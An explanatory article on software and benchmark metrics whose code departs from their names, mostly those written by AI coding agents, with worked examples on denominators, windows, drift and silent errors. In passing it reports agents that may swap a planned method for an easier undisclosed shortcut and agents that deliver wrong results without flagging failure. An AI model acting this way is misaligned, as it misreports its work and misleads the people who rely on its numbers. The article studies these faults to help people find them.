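# When metrics written by AI agents do not compute what their names say

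## What the name of a metric promises

A metric is a number that code repeatedly computes from recorded events and that people or programs use under a name such as "success rate" or "retries". Engineers use dashboards of metrics to monitor software, experiments and AI systems. Few people who look at a dashboard read the code behind it, so they assume the code counts what the name describes. A name-code mismatch occurs when the code computes something that no reasonable reading of the metric's name or description allows. Programmers made such mismatches long before language models could write code. Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and change code over many steps with little human input, now make them too.

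How often they do so is unknown. The nearest large study is about log statements, the lines of code that make a program record what it is doing. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 pull requests (proposed code changes) by agents with 3,276 by people, across 81 open-source repositories. Where both groups added log statements, the agents added 30 percent more per thousand lines of code. People made 72.5 percent of the later repairs to the agents' logging, mostly without raising the matter in code review. Agents therefore write plenty of the code that feeds metrics, but the study did not look at metrics themselves, for which the evidence begins with single cases.

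### A retry count without retries

One well-documented case dates from 24 April 2026 and involves an agent called Bob. Bob runs on gptme, an open-source framework developed by Erik Bjäreholt that gives a language model access to a terminal, files and the web. According to the GitHub profile Bob keeps, it made its first commit in November 2024 and has run autonomously on its own machine since September 2025. By February 2026 it had completed more than 4,000 working sessions and had more than 200 pull requests merged.

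Bob (2026), in *A New Dashboard's First False Signal Was Its Own*, describes adding a panel to the terminal dashboard on which it follows its own sessions. One number on the panel was `retry_depth`. In the docstring, the description that programmers place inside the code, Bob had defined it as "consecutive redundant re-calls of the same tool". The idea was sensible enough. An agent that is stuck tends to call one tool over and over with the same arguments, so a long streak would be a cheap sign of a loop. The code went through the tool calls of a session in order. Lightly rewritten for easier reading, it amounted to this:

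```python
for previous, current in zip(calls, calls[1:]):
    if current.tool == previous.tool:
        streak += 1
        retry_depth = max(retry_depth, streak)
```

Nothing in these lines checks for redundancy. They compare the name of each tool with the name of the one before it, and lengthen the streak whenever the two are equal. That goes badly wrong for sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where a single tool called Bash runs every shell command, whether it searches files, lists a directory or reads the version history. One session sent 121 different commands through Bash and scored 117. (An unbroken run of 121 calls would make 120 repeats. Bob does not explain the missing three, though a call to some other tool along the way could account for them.)

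Bob noticed the figure within twenty minutes of adding the panel. It already knew that the session had finished in under an hour with a respectable grade, which did not fit with 117 retries in a row. It also helped that the panel shared a screen with signals Bob checks every morning. Twenty minutes is a slightly flattering measure, though, because Bob's code was computing these aggregates offline before the panel existed, and the miscounting may well have started then.

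The repair, on the same day, added one condition:

```python
    if current.tool == previous.tool and not previous.success:
```

A call now lengthens the streak only if the previous call was to the same tool and failed. Bob recomputed the metric for eight recent sessions. It dropped to zero in sessions without errors, and in sessions with errors its values were limited and tracked the number of failures. The new condition still ignores the calls' arguments, so the metric doesn't implement part of its original description.

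All this is Bob's own account, which is imprecise in places. Bob describes the repair as five characters, but the added condition is nearly thirty characters long in the original code. The post shows the code from before and after the repair, so readers can check the fault without relying on Bob's word.

### From the thing in the world to the panel

Turning an agent's behavior, such as getting stuck in a loop, into a number takes several steps. Social scientists, who have long had to measure things like democracy or ideology, have names for most of these steps. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework by Adcock and Collier with four levels. The first is the background concept, the broad set of meanings that people attach to a word. The second is the systematized concept, an explicit definition. The third is the measurement instruments, and the fourth is the measurements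 themselves. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) uses the same levels and treats validity problems as mismatches between them.

A software metric passes through much the same stages. It starts from a construct, the thing in the world that the metric is meant to measure. For `retry_depth`, the construct is an agent repeating the same steps without making progress. The definition comes next and states in full what to count: the event, the unit, the population, the time window, the formula, and how to handle missing data. Bob's docstring covered the event and left most of the rest to the code.

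The code then applies the definition, or something close to it, to telemetry (the events, logs and measurements that a running system records about itself). Bob's telemetry comes from gptme's package for tracking agent sessions, which stores each session's model, type of work, duration and outcome, along with what the agent delivered. Counting retries requires a trace, which is a more detailed, step-by-step record of one agent run, including its tool calls and their results. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry, calls a single operation within a trace a "span", and Bob's code goes through a list of these spans.

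The social scientists' framework has no separate level for the name, which comes after the code. A research paper can print a metric's definition next to its result, but a dashboard often shows only the name. A developer who creates a metric in OpenTelemetry must give it a name and a kind, but the unit and description are optional. OpenTelemetry's *How to Name Your Metrics* advises developers to move the service, version and unit out of the name and into metadata, so that the name covers only the quantity. This makes it easier to add up one quantity across many services, but it also means that readers learn nearly everything they know about the computation from two or three words. Some vendors' platforms automatically build dashboards from standard metric names, with charts and aggregations chosen to suit them.

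Finally, the number reaches a panel, which compares it with a threshold and shows it to a reader. Bob's panel flagged any `retry_depth` of 10 or more. Programs can also act on metrics. OpenTelemetry's *Metrics* explains that metrics can trigger an outage alert or start extra capacity when demand is high. An automatic rule with a threshold of 10 would act on a value of 117 that a person might question.

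### A test for a mismatch

Most metric names allow more than one definition. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that broad concepts "admit multiple reasonable definitions" and that evaluations of AI systems often specify none. It is therefore fairer to call a metric mislabelled only when, on inputs that occur in practice, its code departs from every reasonable definition that its name and any description allow, not just from the one a particular reader had in mind.

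Let *D* be the set of reasonable definitions and *c*(*x*) the value that the code returns for an input *x*. There is a mismatch if, for every *d* in *D*, some realistic *x* gives *c*(*x*) ≠ *d*(*x*). A single realistic input on which *c*(*x*) differs from every *d*(*x*) is enough to prove a mismatch.

Bob's session is such an input. No sensible meaning of "retry" gives it a score of 117. If a retry means calling the same tool again with the same arguments, the session scores zero, because all 121 commands were different. If it means another attempt after a failure, a score of 117 would require 117 failed commands in a row, which could hardly happen in a session that went well. Requiring both conditions also gives zero.

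The name "success rate" is ambiguous for agent runs. One team might count the runs that ended without a crash, and another the runs whose output passed its tests. Either definition can be reasonable, but a reader who expects one and gets the other will draw wrong conclusions. Adding a sentence that describes the metric fixes this without any change to the code.

Whether code matches its name can depend on the inputs that occur in practice, so reading the code may not be enough to tell. Bob remarks that gptme's own sessions use a different mix of tools from Claude Code's. A streak of calls to the same tool might be a rough sign of repetition when each tool does one narrow job, but the same four lines of code produce nonsense when one tool does nearly everything.

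The word "reasonable" leaves room for judgement, and the test is weakest for vague names like "quality score", which almost any calculation would satisfy. It is also hard to write a definition that makes such a name more specific. Agarwal and colleagues had a language model write structured definitions of two difficult concepts and compared them with definitions drawn from published research. The expert who assessed "hate-based rhetoric" gave every version 1 out of 5 for clarity, including the one from the literature. That is one person's judgement of one hard concept, and "retry" is much easier to define. But dashboards for AI systems also use labels like "safe" and "helpful", which are closer in difficulty to "hate-based rhetoric".

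### Two faults that look similar

A metric can match its name exactly and still be a poor measure of what people want to know. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, and a model's score is the share of issues for which its code change passes automated tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers from three of those projects review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for their strictness with human work, as they accepted only 68 percent of human-written changes that the projects had merged. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, some broke other code and some did not solve the problem. METR draws no conclusion about the limits of the models, which dated from mid-2024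 to late 2025 and had one attempt each and received no feedback. The score was calculated correctly, and the mistake is to treat the share of changes that pass the tests as the share that are useful.

OpenAI audited 27.6 percent of the same benchmark, a subset made up of problems that models often failed. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, at least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions. The score is still accurate if it is called "tests passed", but calling it "issues resolved" creates a name-code mismatch, because any reasonable definition of a resolved issue includes a fix that works.

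People can also distort a sound metric by aiming at it, an effect often called Goodhart's law. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company in China that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant, with fines for repeated failure. Among those who used the assistant at all, 12 percent sent exactly 200 queries and 95 percent sent no more than 220. About 31 percent of the queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. When branches lowered the target to 100, queries fell by 30 percent, and about nine tenths of the drop came from repeated or off-task queries. Sales per salesperson rose by 7 percent. The counter was accurate throughout, but the target made the count a worse measure of real use of the assistant.

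Each fault needs a different remedy. The company kept its counter and changed the target. Fixing a poor stand-in requires a new definition, so people have to argue about what people value, which Wallach and colleagues call a conceptual debate rather than an operational one. A mismatch between name and code is mostly an operational matter. Once people agree on the range of things a name can mean, they can check the code against it without first settling what reliability or usefulness is.

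One metric can have more than one of these faults. Even a correct implementation of Bob's docstring would miss an agent stuck alternating between two tools, because the agent never builds a streak on either. Catching that kind of loop would require changing the definition as well as the code.

### Wrong from the start, or wrong later

The `retry_depth` code did not match its description when Bob wrote it, but other mismatches develop later, without any change to the code. *When monitoring lies* (Bob, 2026) describes a script that monitored the login token for a Google Calendar connection. Once the token passed a certain age, the script opened an issue reporting that it had expired. Bob writes that this inference from an old token to a broken one "had been true once", since credentials in testing mode lapse after seven days. But the deployment had moved weeks earlier to a production credential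 with a much longer life. The calendar kept syncing while the script kept reporting an expired token, until Bjäreholt asked Bob why it had created the issue.

The script raised an alert rather than displaying a number on a panel, but metrics go wrong in the same way. Semantic drift is a name-code mismatch that develops over time, because the code, the data or the use changed while the name stayed the same. OpenTelemetry gives the example of `nodejs_payment_memory`, a metric name that becomes misleading when a team rewrites the service in Go, even though the memory reading can stay accurate. Even a careful check at launch can't catch this kind of drift, because the mismatch doesn't exist yet. Bob adds that by the time a monitor raises its first false alarm, it has usually caught some real failures, so people still trust it when they no longer should.

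Correcting a metric can also mislead people. Values of `retry_depth` from before and after the repair have the same name but count different things. On a chart that runs across 24 April, retries would seem to drop sharply overnight unless someone recomputed the older values. Bob reports recomputing them for eight sessions. *REGAL* (2026), a design for supplying company telemetry to AI agents, keeps an untouched archive of the raw data and a version history for every calculation, so a team can recompute past values after changing a definition.

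## Where the code can depart from the name

Code has to specify every part of a metric's definition, from which event to count to how to treat missing data, while a name usually specifies only one or two. Suppose a panel shows a "task success rate", described as the "share of tasks that the agent completed correctly". Of 1,000 tasks, the agent finished 700 correctly and 100 wrongly, 120 timed out, and 80 crashed. A reader would expect 70 percent, but a program can produce quite different values from the same tasks.

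| What the code does | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Counts correct tasks out of all tasks | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |
| Counts every finished task as a success | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |
| Leaves timeouts and crashes out of the total | 700 / 800 | 87.5% |
| Counts every finished task and leaves out all others | 800 / 800 | 100% |
| Divides by attempts instead of tasks | 700 / 1,400 | 50% |
| Averages the rates of two groups | (67.8% + 90%) / 2 | 78.9% |
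| Fills two missing days in ten with 100% | (8 × 70% + 2 × 100%) / 10 | 76% |

Each calculation is an ordinary division or average that runs without an error.

### The event

People read "success" as a correct result, but code often takes it from a status field that may record only that the run ended normally. *Exception Handling*, in the documentation for MASEval, a library for benchmarking agents, defines the status "success" as "Task completed normally". In the example, using that status counts the 100 wrong results along with the 700 right ones and gives a success rate of 80 percent.

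A status field can also hide real successes. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which examines whether failures come from the model or from the software around it, separates normal termination from correctness. If a run produces the right result and the backend then exits abnormally, it still counts as a task success, though not as a clean run. Code that checked only for "status=success" would miss that task success.

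Checking the outcome helps, but the code can still check for the wrong event. τ-bench tests agents on customer service for an airline and a retailer, and judges them mainly by whether the database ends up in the correct state. The agent should refuse some requests, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and in those cases the correct final state is the original one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6.0 percent of the retail tasks. An accurate name for that score is therefore "database in the correct state" rather than "request handled".

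Ordinary web monitoring has the same problem. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a guide to setting reliability targets, gives an example availability rate based on the status codes that web servers return. Codes in the 500s, which signal a server fault, count as failures, and all others count as successes, including the 404 that a visitor gets for a missing page. This suits a team that wants to know whether its servers respond. But someone who takes "successful requests" to mean that visitors found what they wanted will overrate the service whenever a faulty release breaks its links.

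### The unit

Agents often get several attempts at a task, and the log then holds one row per attempt. Suppose the software that runs the agent makes two more attempts at each of the 200 tasks that timed out or crashed, and every retry fails. The log now has 1,400 rows, of which 700 are successes, so code that averages over the rows gives 50 percent. That is a correct success rate for attempts, but it falls whenever someone allows more retries and the extra ones fail, even though the agent solves just as many tasks.

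Retries can also raise a success rate. If an agent succeeds on 60 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will solve 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6 percent of tasks within three attempts. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark of 12 infrastructure tasks with three attempts at each, reports the rate per attempt and the best-of-three result separately, because one good run in three is weak evidence of reliability.

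Automatic retries after an error are harder to spot. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can rerun a sample (one test case) that ends in an error. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that if a bug in the agent occurs only on certain inputs, the framework reruns those inputs more often and gives the agent extra chances to succeed on them.

Some rows can also matter more than others. Google's guide gives the example of a mobile game's league table. A team could measure freshness as the share of records that are up to date, or as the share of players' requests that returned up-to-date data. Counting records gives a stale entry that nobody opens the same weight as one that thousands of players see, so Google counts requests.

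### The population and the denominator

A "share of tasks" suggests a share of all the tasks, but evaluation software often divides by only the tasks that received a score. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four samples: one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one error during scoring, and one grading-model verdict that the software can't read. If the run continues after the error, Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because it divides by only the two samples that received a score.

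There is a good reason for this, since a run in which the test machinery breaks gives no information about the agent. But developers disagree about which failures to blame on the machinery. By default, MASEval leaves out timeouts as well as infrastructure errors, which gives 87.5 percent in the example. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, treats a timeout as the agent's failure and leaves out only errors that occur before the agent can start. If all 80 crashes were of that kind, its "resolved rate" would be 700 out of 920, or 76.1 percent. It also reports a "pass rate" over all tasks, so each denominator has its own name. *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, counts both crashes and runs that exceed its step limit as failures, which would give 70 percent.

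Such a number can be hard to reconstruct afterwards. A sample report in MASEval's documentation shows 100 tasks and a success rate of 65.22 percent, which is 60 out of 92. The documentation recommends scoring only normal completions and agent errors, and the report lists 60 normal completions and 8 agent errors. Under that rule, the rate would be 60 out of 68, or 88.2 percent. The report is only an illustration, but a reader who saw only the rate could not notice the discrepancy.

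In the example, the metric comes out at 100 percent if the code counts tasks by status for the numerator and by score for the denominator. Both counts then equal the number of finished tasks, so the metric can't fall however badly the agent does.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 problems, are not all computed on the same set of problems. OpenAI reported 54.6 percent for GPT-4.1 after leaving out 23 problems whose solutions could not run on its infrastructure, and added that counting them as zero would give 52.1 percent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* gives 74.9 percent for GPT-5, again without 23 problems. Counting those as zero would lower the score to about 71.5 percent. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, that research group tests on 484 problems, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models. A difference of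 two or three points can change the ranking of closely matched models.

Reports can expose exclusions by giving coverage, the number of scored runs divided by the number of planned runs. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, reports 99.47 percent coverage for its additional experiments, with 2,062 of 2,073 runs scored. In the example, coverage would be 80 percent, and a reader could multiply it by the 87.5 percent rate to get the rate over all tasks, 70 percent.

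Excluding samples for the sake of one metric can also change others. LatticeFlow AI's *Action Rules*, the documentation of a commercial evaluation tool, warns that excluding a sample removes it from every metric of the task. A rule that drops non-English answers so they don't distort a correctness score also removes them from the tone and latency metrics.

### The time window

A daily success rate may count only the tasks that have ended, although its name implies that it covers all of that day's tasks. Tasks that time out take the longest, so their results arrive last. If 700 of a day's 1,000 tasks succeed and the slowest 120 time out, a panel that refreshes while only those 120 are still running shows 700 out of 880, or 79.5 percent. The rate then falls to 70 percent as the timeouts are recorded. Comparing the early figure with the previous day's final one can therefore show a false improvement.

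The length of the window also matters. Google's guide calculates availability over the previous seven days. If an agent that normally succeeds on 70 percent of its tasks fails all of them for a day, its seven-day rate drops only to 60 percent (assuming equal numbers of tasks each day). Prometheus, an open-source monitoring system, has a metric type called a summary, in which the monitored program computes percentiles over a window that its developers set in advance. Prometheus' *Histograms and summaries* explains that no one can recalculate these percentiles later for another window. A chart covering the last hour may therefore consist of ten-minute percentiles.

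When tasks have a time limit, a "success rate" counts only successes within that limit, which the name leaves out. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, studied the effect on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out in a command-line terminal. At the default limit, timeouts made up more than half of the failed trials. With GPT-5.4, a longer limit closed a gap of 20 percentage points between different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools. With GPT-5.4 mini, it cut the gap from 30 points to 5. Much of the apparent difference in ability was a difference in speed, so "success within the time limit" would have been a better name for the score.

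### The way values combine

Dashboards often combine numbers that other code has already computed. Suppose the 1,000 tasks came from two groups, with 610 successes out of 900 in the large group and 90 out of 100 in the small one. The rates are 67.8 and 90 percent, and their plain average is 78.9 percent. That average gives both groups equal weight, although the metric's name implies a rate across all tasks. Weighting each rate by its group's share of the tasks gives the expected 70 percent (0.9 × 67.8 + 0.1 × 90). It is simpler to add up the successes and the tasks first and then divide once, as Prometheus recommends for averages across several sources.

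With percentiles, no weighting rescues the result. The 95th percentile of task duration is the time within which 95 percent of the tasks end. Take two servers, A and B, with 100 tasks each. On A, 94 tasks take 1 second and 6 take 10 seconds, so the 95th percentile is 10 seconds. On B it is 100 seconds, which can come about in different ways:

- If 94 of B's tasks take 1 second and 6 take 100 seconds, the 95th percentile of all 200 tasks is 10 seconds.
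- If all of B's tasks take 100 seconds, the 95th percentile of all 200 tasks is 100 seconds.

The two servers' percentiles and task counts are the same in both cases. Any formula that uses only these numbers returns the same answer both times, so it is wrong at least once. The plain average, 55 seconds, is wrong both times. Prometheus calls such averages "statistically nonsensical" and advises developers to instead store histograms, which count how many observations fall into each range of durations. The system can add these counts across servers and estimate the overall percentile from the totals.

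### Missing data

A line without gaps suggests that every day has data. Suppose the 1,000 tasks ran over ten days, 100 a day, with 70 successes each day, and the records for two days are lost. Code that skips those days still gives 70 percent, but for only 800 tasks. Code that fills them with zero gives 56 percent. Code that fills them with 100 percent gives 76 percent, and this can happen without anyone intending it. If a program computes success as one minus the share of logged failures, it gives 100 percent for a day with no log because it finds no failures.

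Counting missing results as failures, as SpatialBench does, is cautious for a success rate but inflates a count of bad behavior. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) had four language-model agents each run a company in a simulated supply chain and recorded how often they tried to break the rules. When a call to a model failed, the environment treated it as "no valid order", so the company ordered nothing that period and the log gained a rule violation. This happened in 22 of 288 decisions for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 8 of 288 for GPT-6 Luna. Amar then changed the environment to record failed calls separately and reran both models. Each had one real violation.

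The false zero orders also entered the "bullwhip ratio", the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. The size of the resulting error is hard to know, because two sets of games with GPT-6 Luna, played with the same settings and no failed calls, differed on this ratio by a factor of up to 17. Amar recommends separately reporting the number of cases in which the agent never made a decision.

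Some missing data leaves no trace. A server's log doesn't contain requests that never reached the server. According to Google's guide, a count of processed records can miss records that the pipeline failed to detect because of a configuration mistake. When an Inspect process dies, its main log can lack samples that the agent had completed but the program had not yet written to disk, though they can be recovered from a separate buffer for three days. If the 80 crashes in the example had also kept those tasks out of the log, the code would count 920 tasks and report 76.1 percent.

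### How a correct metric drifts

New data sources are one cause of semantic drift. Suppose 200 tasks from a second agent join the original 1,000, and the second agent's software records "success" whenever a run ends. If all 200 runs end, the success rate rises from 70 to 75 percent, regardless of how many tasks the second agent got right. A new source can also be missing from the result. With the older type of Prometheus histogram, the share of requests that take under 300 milliseconds is available only if a source has a range boundary at exactly that value. If only some sources have that boundary, Prometheus returns an incomplete result without warning.

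The meaning of an upstream event can change while the metric's code stays the same. Suppose the event "completed" used to appear after a task passed its tests, and a new software release emits it as soon as the agent stops. The success rate then jumps from 70 to 80 percent. Outside changes also affected Terminal-Bench 2.0 within months of its release. Its developers had reviewed the tasks carefully beforehand, yet Buchanan and colleagues found that 28 of the 89 needed repair. About 12 of those 28 (43 percent) needed it because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package, a public interface or a web page, so an agent could fail for reasons unrelated to its ability.

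Buchanan and colleagues reran 19 agents on the repaired version. Some gained more than 10 points in accuracy, the two weakest lost accuracy, and agents moved by up to three places in the ranking. Drift alone does not explain these changes, because more than half of the 28 tasks had instructions that conflicted with their tests, and the largest gains came mostly from repairing such tasks.

A later edit, even to a single setting, can also change the formula. In UK AISI's example with four samples, accuracy is one out of two. Suppose the sample with the error had failed while the model was still working on it, and someone turns on the option to score such samples anyway. If the unfinished work counts as incorrect, accuracy becomes one out of three under the same name. Anthropic similarly changed the set of problems behind its SWE-bench Verified score when it moved from 489 problems to 500. Labels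 on old traces have the same problem when a detector is revised.

### When the description is wrong

A metric's written description can also become outdated while the code stays the same, or it may never have been true. No large study has compared metric descriptions with code, but a similar study has examined the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. These context files, with names such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, describe a project to an agent at the start of each session. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked 3,602 of them, from 3,346 open-source projects, against the code and its history.

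The study covered two kinds of statement. Path claims name a file or folder, and a program checked whether each of 41,090 paths existed. Dependency rules state which parts of the code may import which others. A language model turned sentences into checkable rules and the first author reviewed every one, which yielded 184 rules from 115 projects. An ordinary program then searched the code for imports that broke them.

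Few of the path claims were wrong. The program failed to find 5.3 percent of the paths, but many of these were examples or other text that made no claim about the project. After reviewing a sample by hand, Ghimire and Damian estimated that 2.2 percent of the claims were real errors, close to the 3.5 percent for READMEs written for people. Slightly more than half of the real errors had been there from the start. Of the claims that were right at first, 2.6 percent went stale during a median follow-up of 1.7 months, usually within weeks. Developers or their agents fixed 61 percent of these, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had been stale for a median of 59 days when the study ended.

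An earlier study by Treude and Baltes, which Ghimire and Damian cite, found outdated references to code elements in 23.0 percent of 356 repositories. That figure counts repositories with at least one outdated reference, so it can't be compared directly with the share of references that are outdated.

Dependency rules did much worse. The code already broke 33 of the 184 rules, or 18 percent, on the day developers wrote them. The true share is probably higher, because a check of 40 rules that seemed to hold found 5 that the code also broke. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the imports that broke the rule were older than the project's first context file. One file told agents not to import a certain package in business code, but the business code imported it in 107 places. Many such rules seem to describe the design a team wants, sometimes in the middle of a migration, without mentioning that the code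 doesn't follow it yet. Nearly all the rules that started out false stayed false, and only 4 of the 184 held at first and failed later.

Most of these false rules, 24 of the 33, came from commits with no visible trace of a coding agent. Later commits with such a trace added new breaks about 1.8 times as often as those without, but this comparison is based on only 14 breaks and is not statistically significant.

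The median file had a history of 67 days, so the study can't show how descriptions age over years. How far its findings apply to metrics depends on which kind of statement a metric's description resembles. Ghimire and Damian suggest that path claims stay accurate partly because an agent fails visibly when a path is wrong. A false description on a dashboard causes no such failure, since the panel keeps showing numbers. In that respect the description is closer to a dependency rule, and if it is wrong on the first day, it will probably stay wrong until someone compares it with the code.

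## Honest errors in measurement code written by agents

A coding agent can write a wrong metric without having anything to gain from it. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add the average time to fix a bug to a team's dashboard. The agent finds that the team's bug tracker stores an opening date and a closing date for each report, and writes two lines:

```python
closed = [bug for bug in bugs if bug.closed_at]
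days_to_fix = mean((bug.closed_at - bug.opened_at).days for bug in closed)
```

The developer did not say what counts as a fix or what to do with bugs that are still open, and the agent settled both questions without raising them. It treats every closed report as a fixed bug and leaves out the open ones. Subtracting one date from another is the usual way to measure a duration, and it gives a sensible answer here as long as people close reports only after fixing the bug.

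Suppose ten reports came in last month. The team fixed six bugs in two days each, closed two duplicate reports on the day they arrived, and still has two bugs open. The code gives (6 × 2 + 2 × 0) / 8 = 1.5 days, although each fix took two days. The program raises no error, and 1.5 days is a believable figure. A test may not catch the mistake either. If the agent makes up a report that opens on Monday and closes on Wednesday and checks that the result is two days, the test will pass, because it rests on the same assumption as the code.

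The example is invented. The closest studies cover logging, evaluation code, data analysis and descriptions of code changes. Each examines part of the process that turns an open-ended request into a number nobody questions, but none measures how often monitoring metrics don't match their names.

### Requests that leave the definition open

Developers rarely tell an agent what to record. In their study of log statements, Ouatiti and colleagues looked for logging instructions in the issues linked to agents' pull requests and in the repositories' instruction files. Of the 1,308 pull requests with at least one of these sources, only 61 (4.7 percent) came with any instruction about logging. The true share may be higher, because instructions typed into a chat window are not public.

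Agents often failed to follow explicit requests about logging. The study reports a 67 percent failure rate for constructive requests, presumably those to add or change logging. This figure seems to rest on just 15 instructions in issues, of which agents followed 5. Two of the 15 were requests to remove logs, and without them agents failed on 8 of 13, or 62 percent. Agents did worse with instruction files, following 3 of 36 requests to add logging, though some agents may never have read the file. Precise wording didn't seem to help. Agents followed 3 of the 11 issue instructions that named details such as files, log levels or frameworks, and 2 of the 4 vague ones.

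In the same study, people made 72.5 percent of the later repairs to agents' logging, compared with 99.5 percent for pull requests written by people. Later commits revised the logging in 77.2 percent of the agents' pull requests that touched it, and in 81.6 percent of people's. The 72.5 percent figure is therefore not evidence that agents' logging needs more repairs than people's.

Even a detailed request can leave open a choice that greatly changes the result. *DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark of 641 data-science problems, includes a task on 732 social-media posts. The agent had to clean the text, score each post's mood with the standard tool VADER, and label the post positive, neutral or negative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran VADER on the original text, to preserve context, and found 63.7 percent of the posts positive, while the reference answer was 47.8 percent. According to the language model that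 graded the answers, the reference had probably used the cleaned text, and the difference came from method rather than error. Sonnet's report mentioned that it used the original text, but a panel headed "positive posts" would show only the percentage.

### Filling the gap with a common pattern

Agents are better at deciding where to measure than what to record. In *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 1,223 functions from 18 code bases, removed every statement that produced logs, traces or metrics, and had agents write replacements. They scored the replacements against the originals on placement and content. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and fall if the agent omits something or adds something unnecessary.

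GPT-5.5 scored 0.55 for placement and 0.36 for content with no hint about monitoring. When the researchers told it to make the code easier to monitor, it wrote 4.9 statements per function instead of 2.1, but its content score fell to 0.26 because most of the extra material did not match the originals. Giving it examples from the same file raised the content score to 0.38.

The content score is a rough measure because it compares words. It penalizes an agent that records the right thing under a different name, and it can give credit for a metric that has the right name but the wrong calculation.

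Tao and colleagues also had three models build small networked systems from 200 specifications. They then broke the systems in 13 ways, such as stopping the database or shifting the clock, and searched the logs for any explicit sign of the fault. Among the systems that ran, they found one for 6.6 percent of faults in those built by GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.6 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their headline range of 5 to 14 percent also counts faults planned for systems that never ran. In one system with a shifted clock, the log kept recording requests with a success status code, so a success rate based on those codes would have looked normal.

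Ouatiti and colleagues searched only logs, because the metrics and traces in these systems were often incomplete or missing. Logs still matter for metrics, because calculating a success rate requires a record of successes. They noticed that messages confirming a normal event, such as "operation completed", were more common in logging code written by people than in code written by agents.

*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, comes closest to direct evidence on metrics. The researchers gave Claude models the source code of 20 AI agents, in most setups along with traces of their runs, and asked for code to evaluate them. In one setup, the model wrote a plan first. For a career adviser, the plan was to have an expert rate the answers from 1 to 5, but the code called `check_keyword_presence()` instead. For a trip planner,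 the code searched each itinerary for 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" scored the same as a detailed plan for a visit.

The study includes a function, `evaluate_location_matching`, whose code does not match its name. It was meant to check whether a hotel-search agent had found hotels in the right place. If the user asked for San Francisco's financial district, the function returned 1 when the answer mentioned the financial district and 0.5 when it mentioned only San Francisco. It returned 0 in every other case, so a correct answer to a request for Chicago would score 0. The model had written the function without access to current documentation for the evaluation library, and fell back on comparing strings.

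Such fallbacks were common. In the four setups without special guidance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used keyword counts for 7 to 15 of the 20 agents, though often alongside a language model that judged the answers. The number fell to 4 with EvalAgent, the team's own tool, which supplies instructions and code templates for evaluation.

When the model planned first, its code caught errors so broadly that it rarely crashed, but it often misread the format of the traces and then returned zero for every metric. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted an evaluation as successful only if it ran and gave meaningful results. They rejected code whose metrics were always zero or constant, code that ran on made-up data, and code that took the agent's own answer as the correct one. By this standard, Sonnet succeeded in 12 of 40 cases when it planned first, 14 of 40 when it wrote the code directly, and 26 of 40 with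 EvalAgent.

Direct coding also succeeded less often when the researchers asked for more metrics. It succeeded 55 percent of the time for a single metric and 30 percent of the time for five, and most dashboards have more than five.

The success rates probably understate the problem, because a keyword count that varies from run to run is neither zero nor constant and can pass. On the other hand, the models date from 2025, and the team was promoting its own tool. The study also can't establish whether an error was honest or a shortcut. A model that plans an expert review and then counts words may have lost track of its plan, or it may have chosen an easier method, as research agents sometimes do without disclosing it.

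### Wrong results in normal form

A silent error is a wrong result that looks normal and comes with no sign of failure. Yan, Deng and colleagues audited such errors in *Fail Loudly* (September 2026). They ran DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own work, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks, and it scored zero on 580. In 405 of those 580 runs (69.8 percent), it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any problem.

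The 69.8 percent is a share of failures. The silent errors found in the audit affected 38.4 percent of all 1,054 tasks, and 41.8 percent of the 970 tasks for which DS-STAR delivered a result. The real total may be higher, because the audit covered only runs that scored zero, not those that earned partial credit.

The researchers sorted the silent errors into five types: selecting the wrong data or scope, transforming the data incorrectly, miscalculating, delivering the wrong output, and relying on data that the agent made up or could not support. Errors of selection or scope, such as choosing the wrong population or time window for a metric, were the most common and affected 17.6 percent of the delivered results. Transformation errors were next, at 12.4 percent.

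A transformation error can be simple. One task asked for two top-five rankings side by side, which should give a table of five rows. An agent merged the two lists without specifying which rows matched, so the program paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced 25 rows. In another case, an agent lost a year of data by combining two tables with an inner join, which keeps only entries that appear in both.

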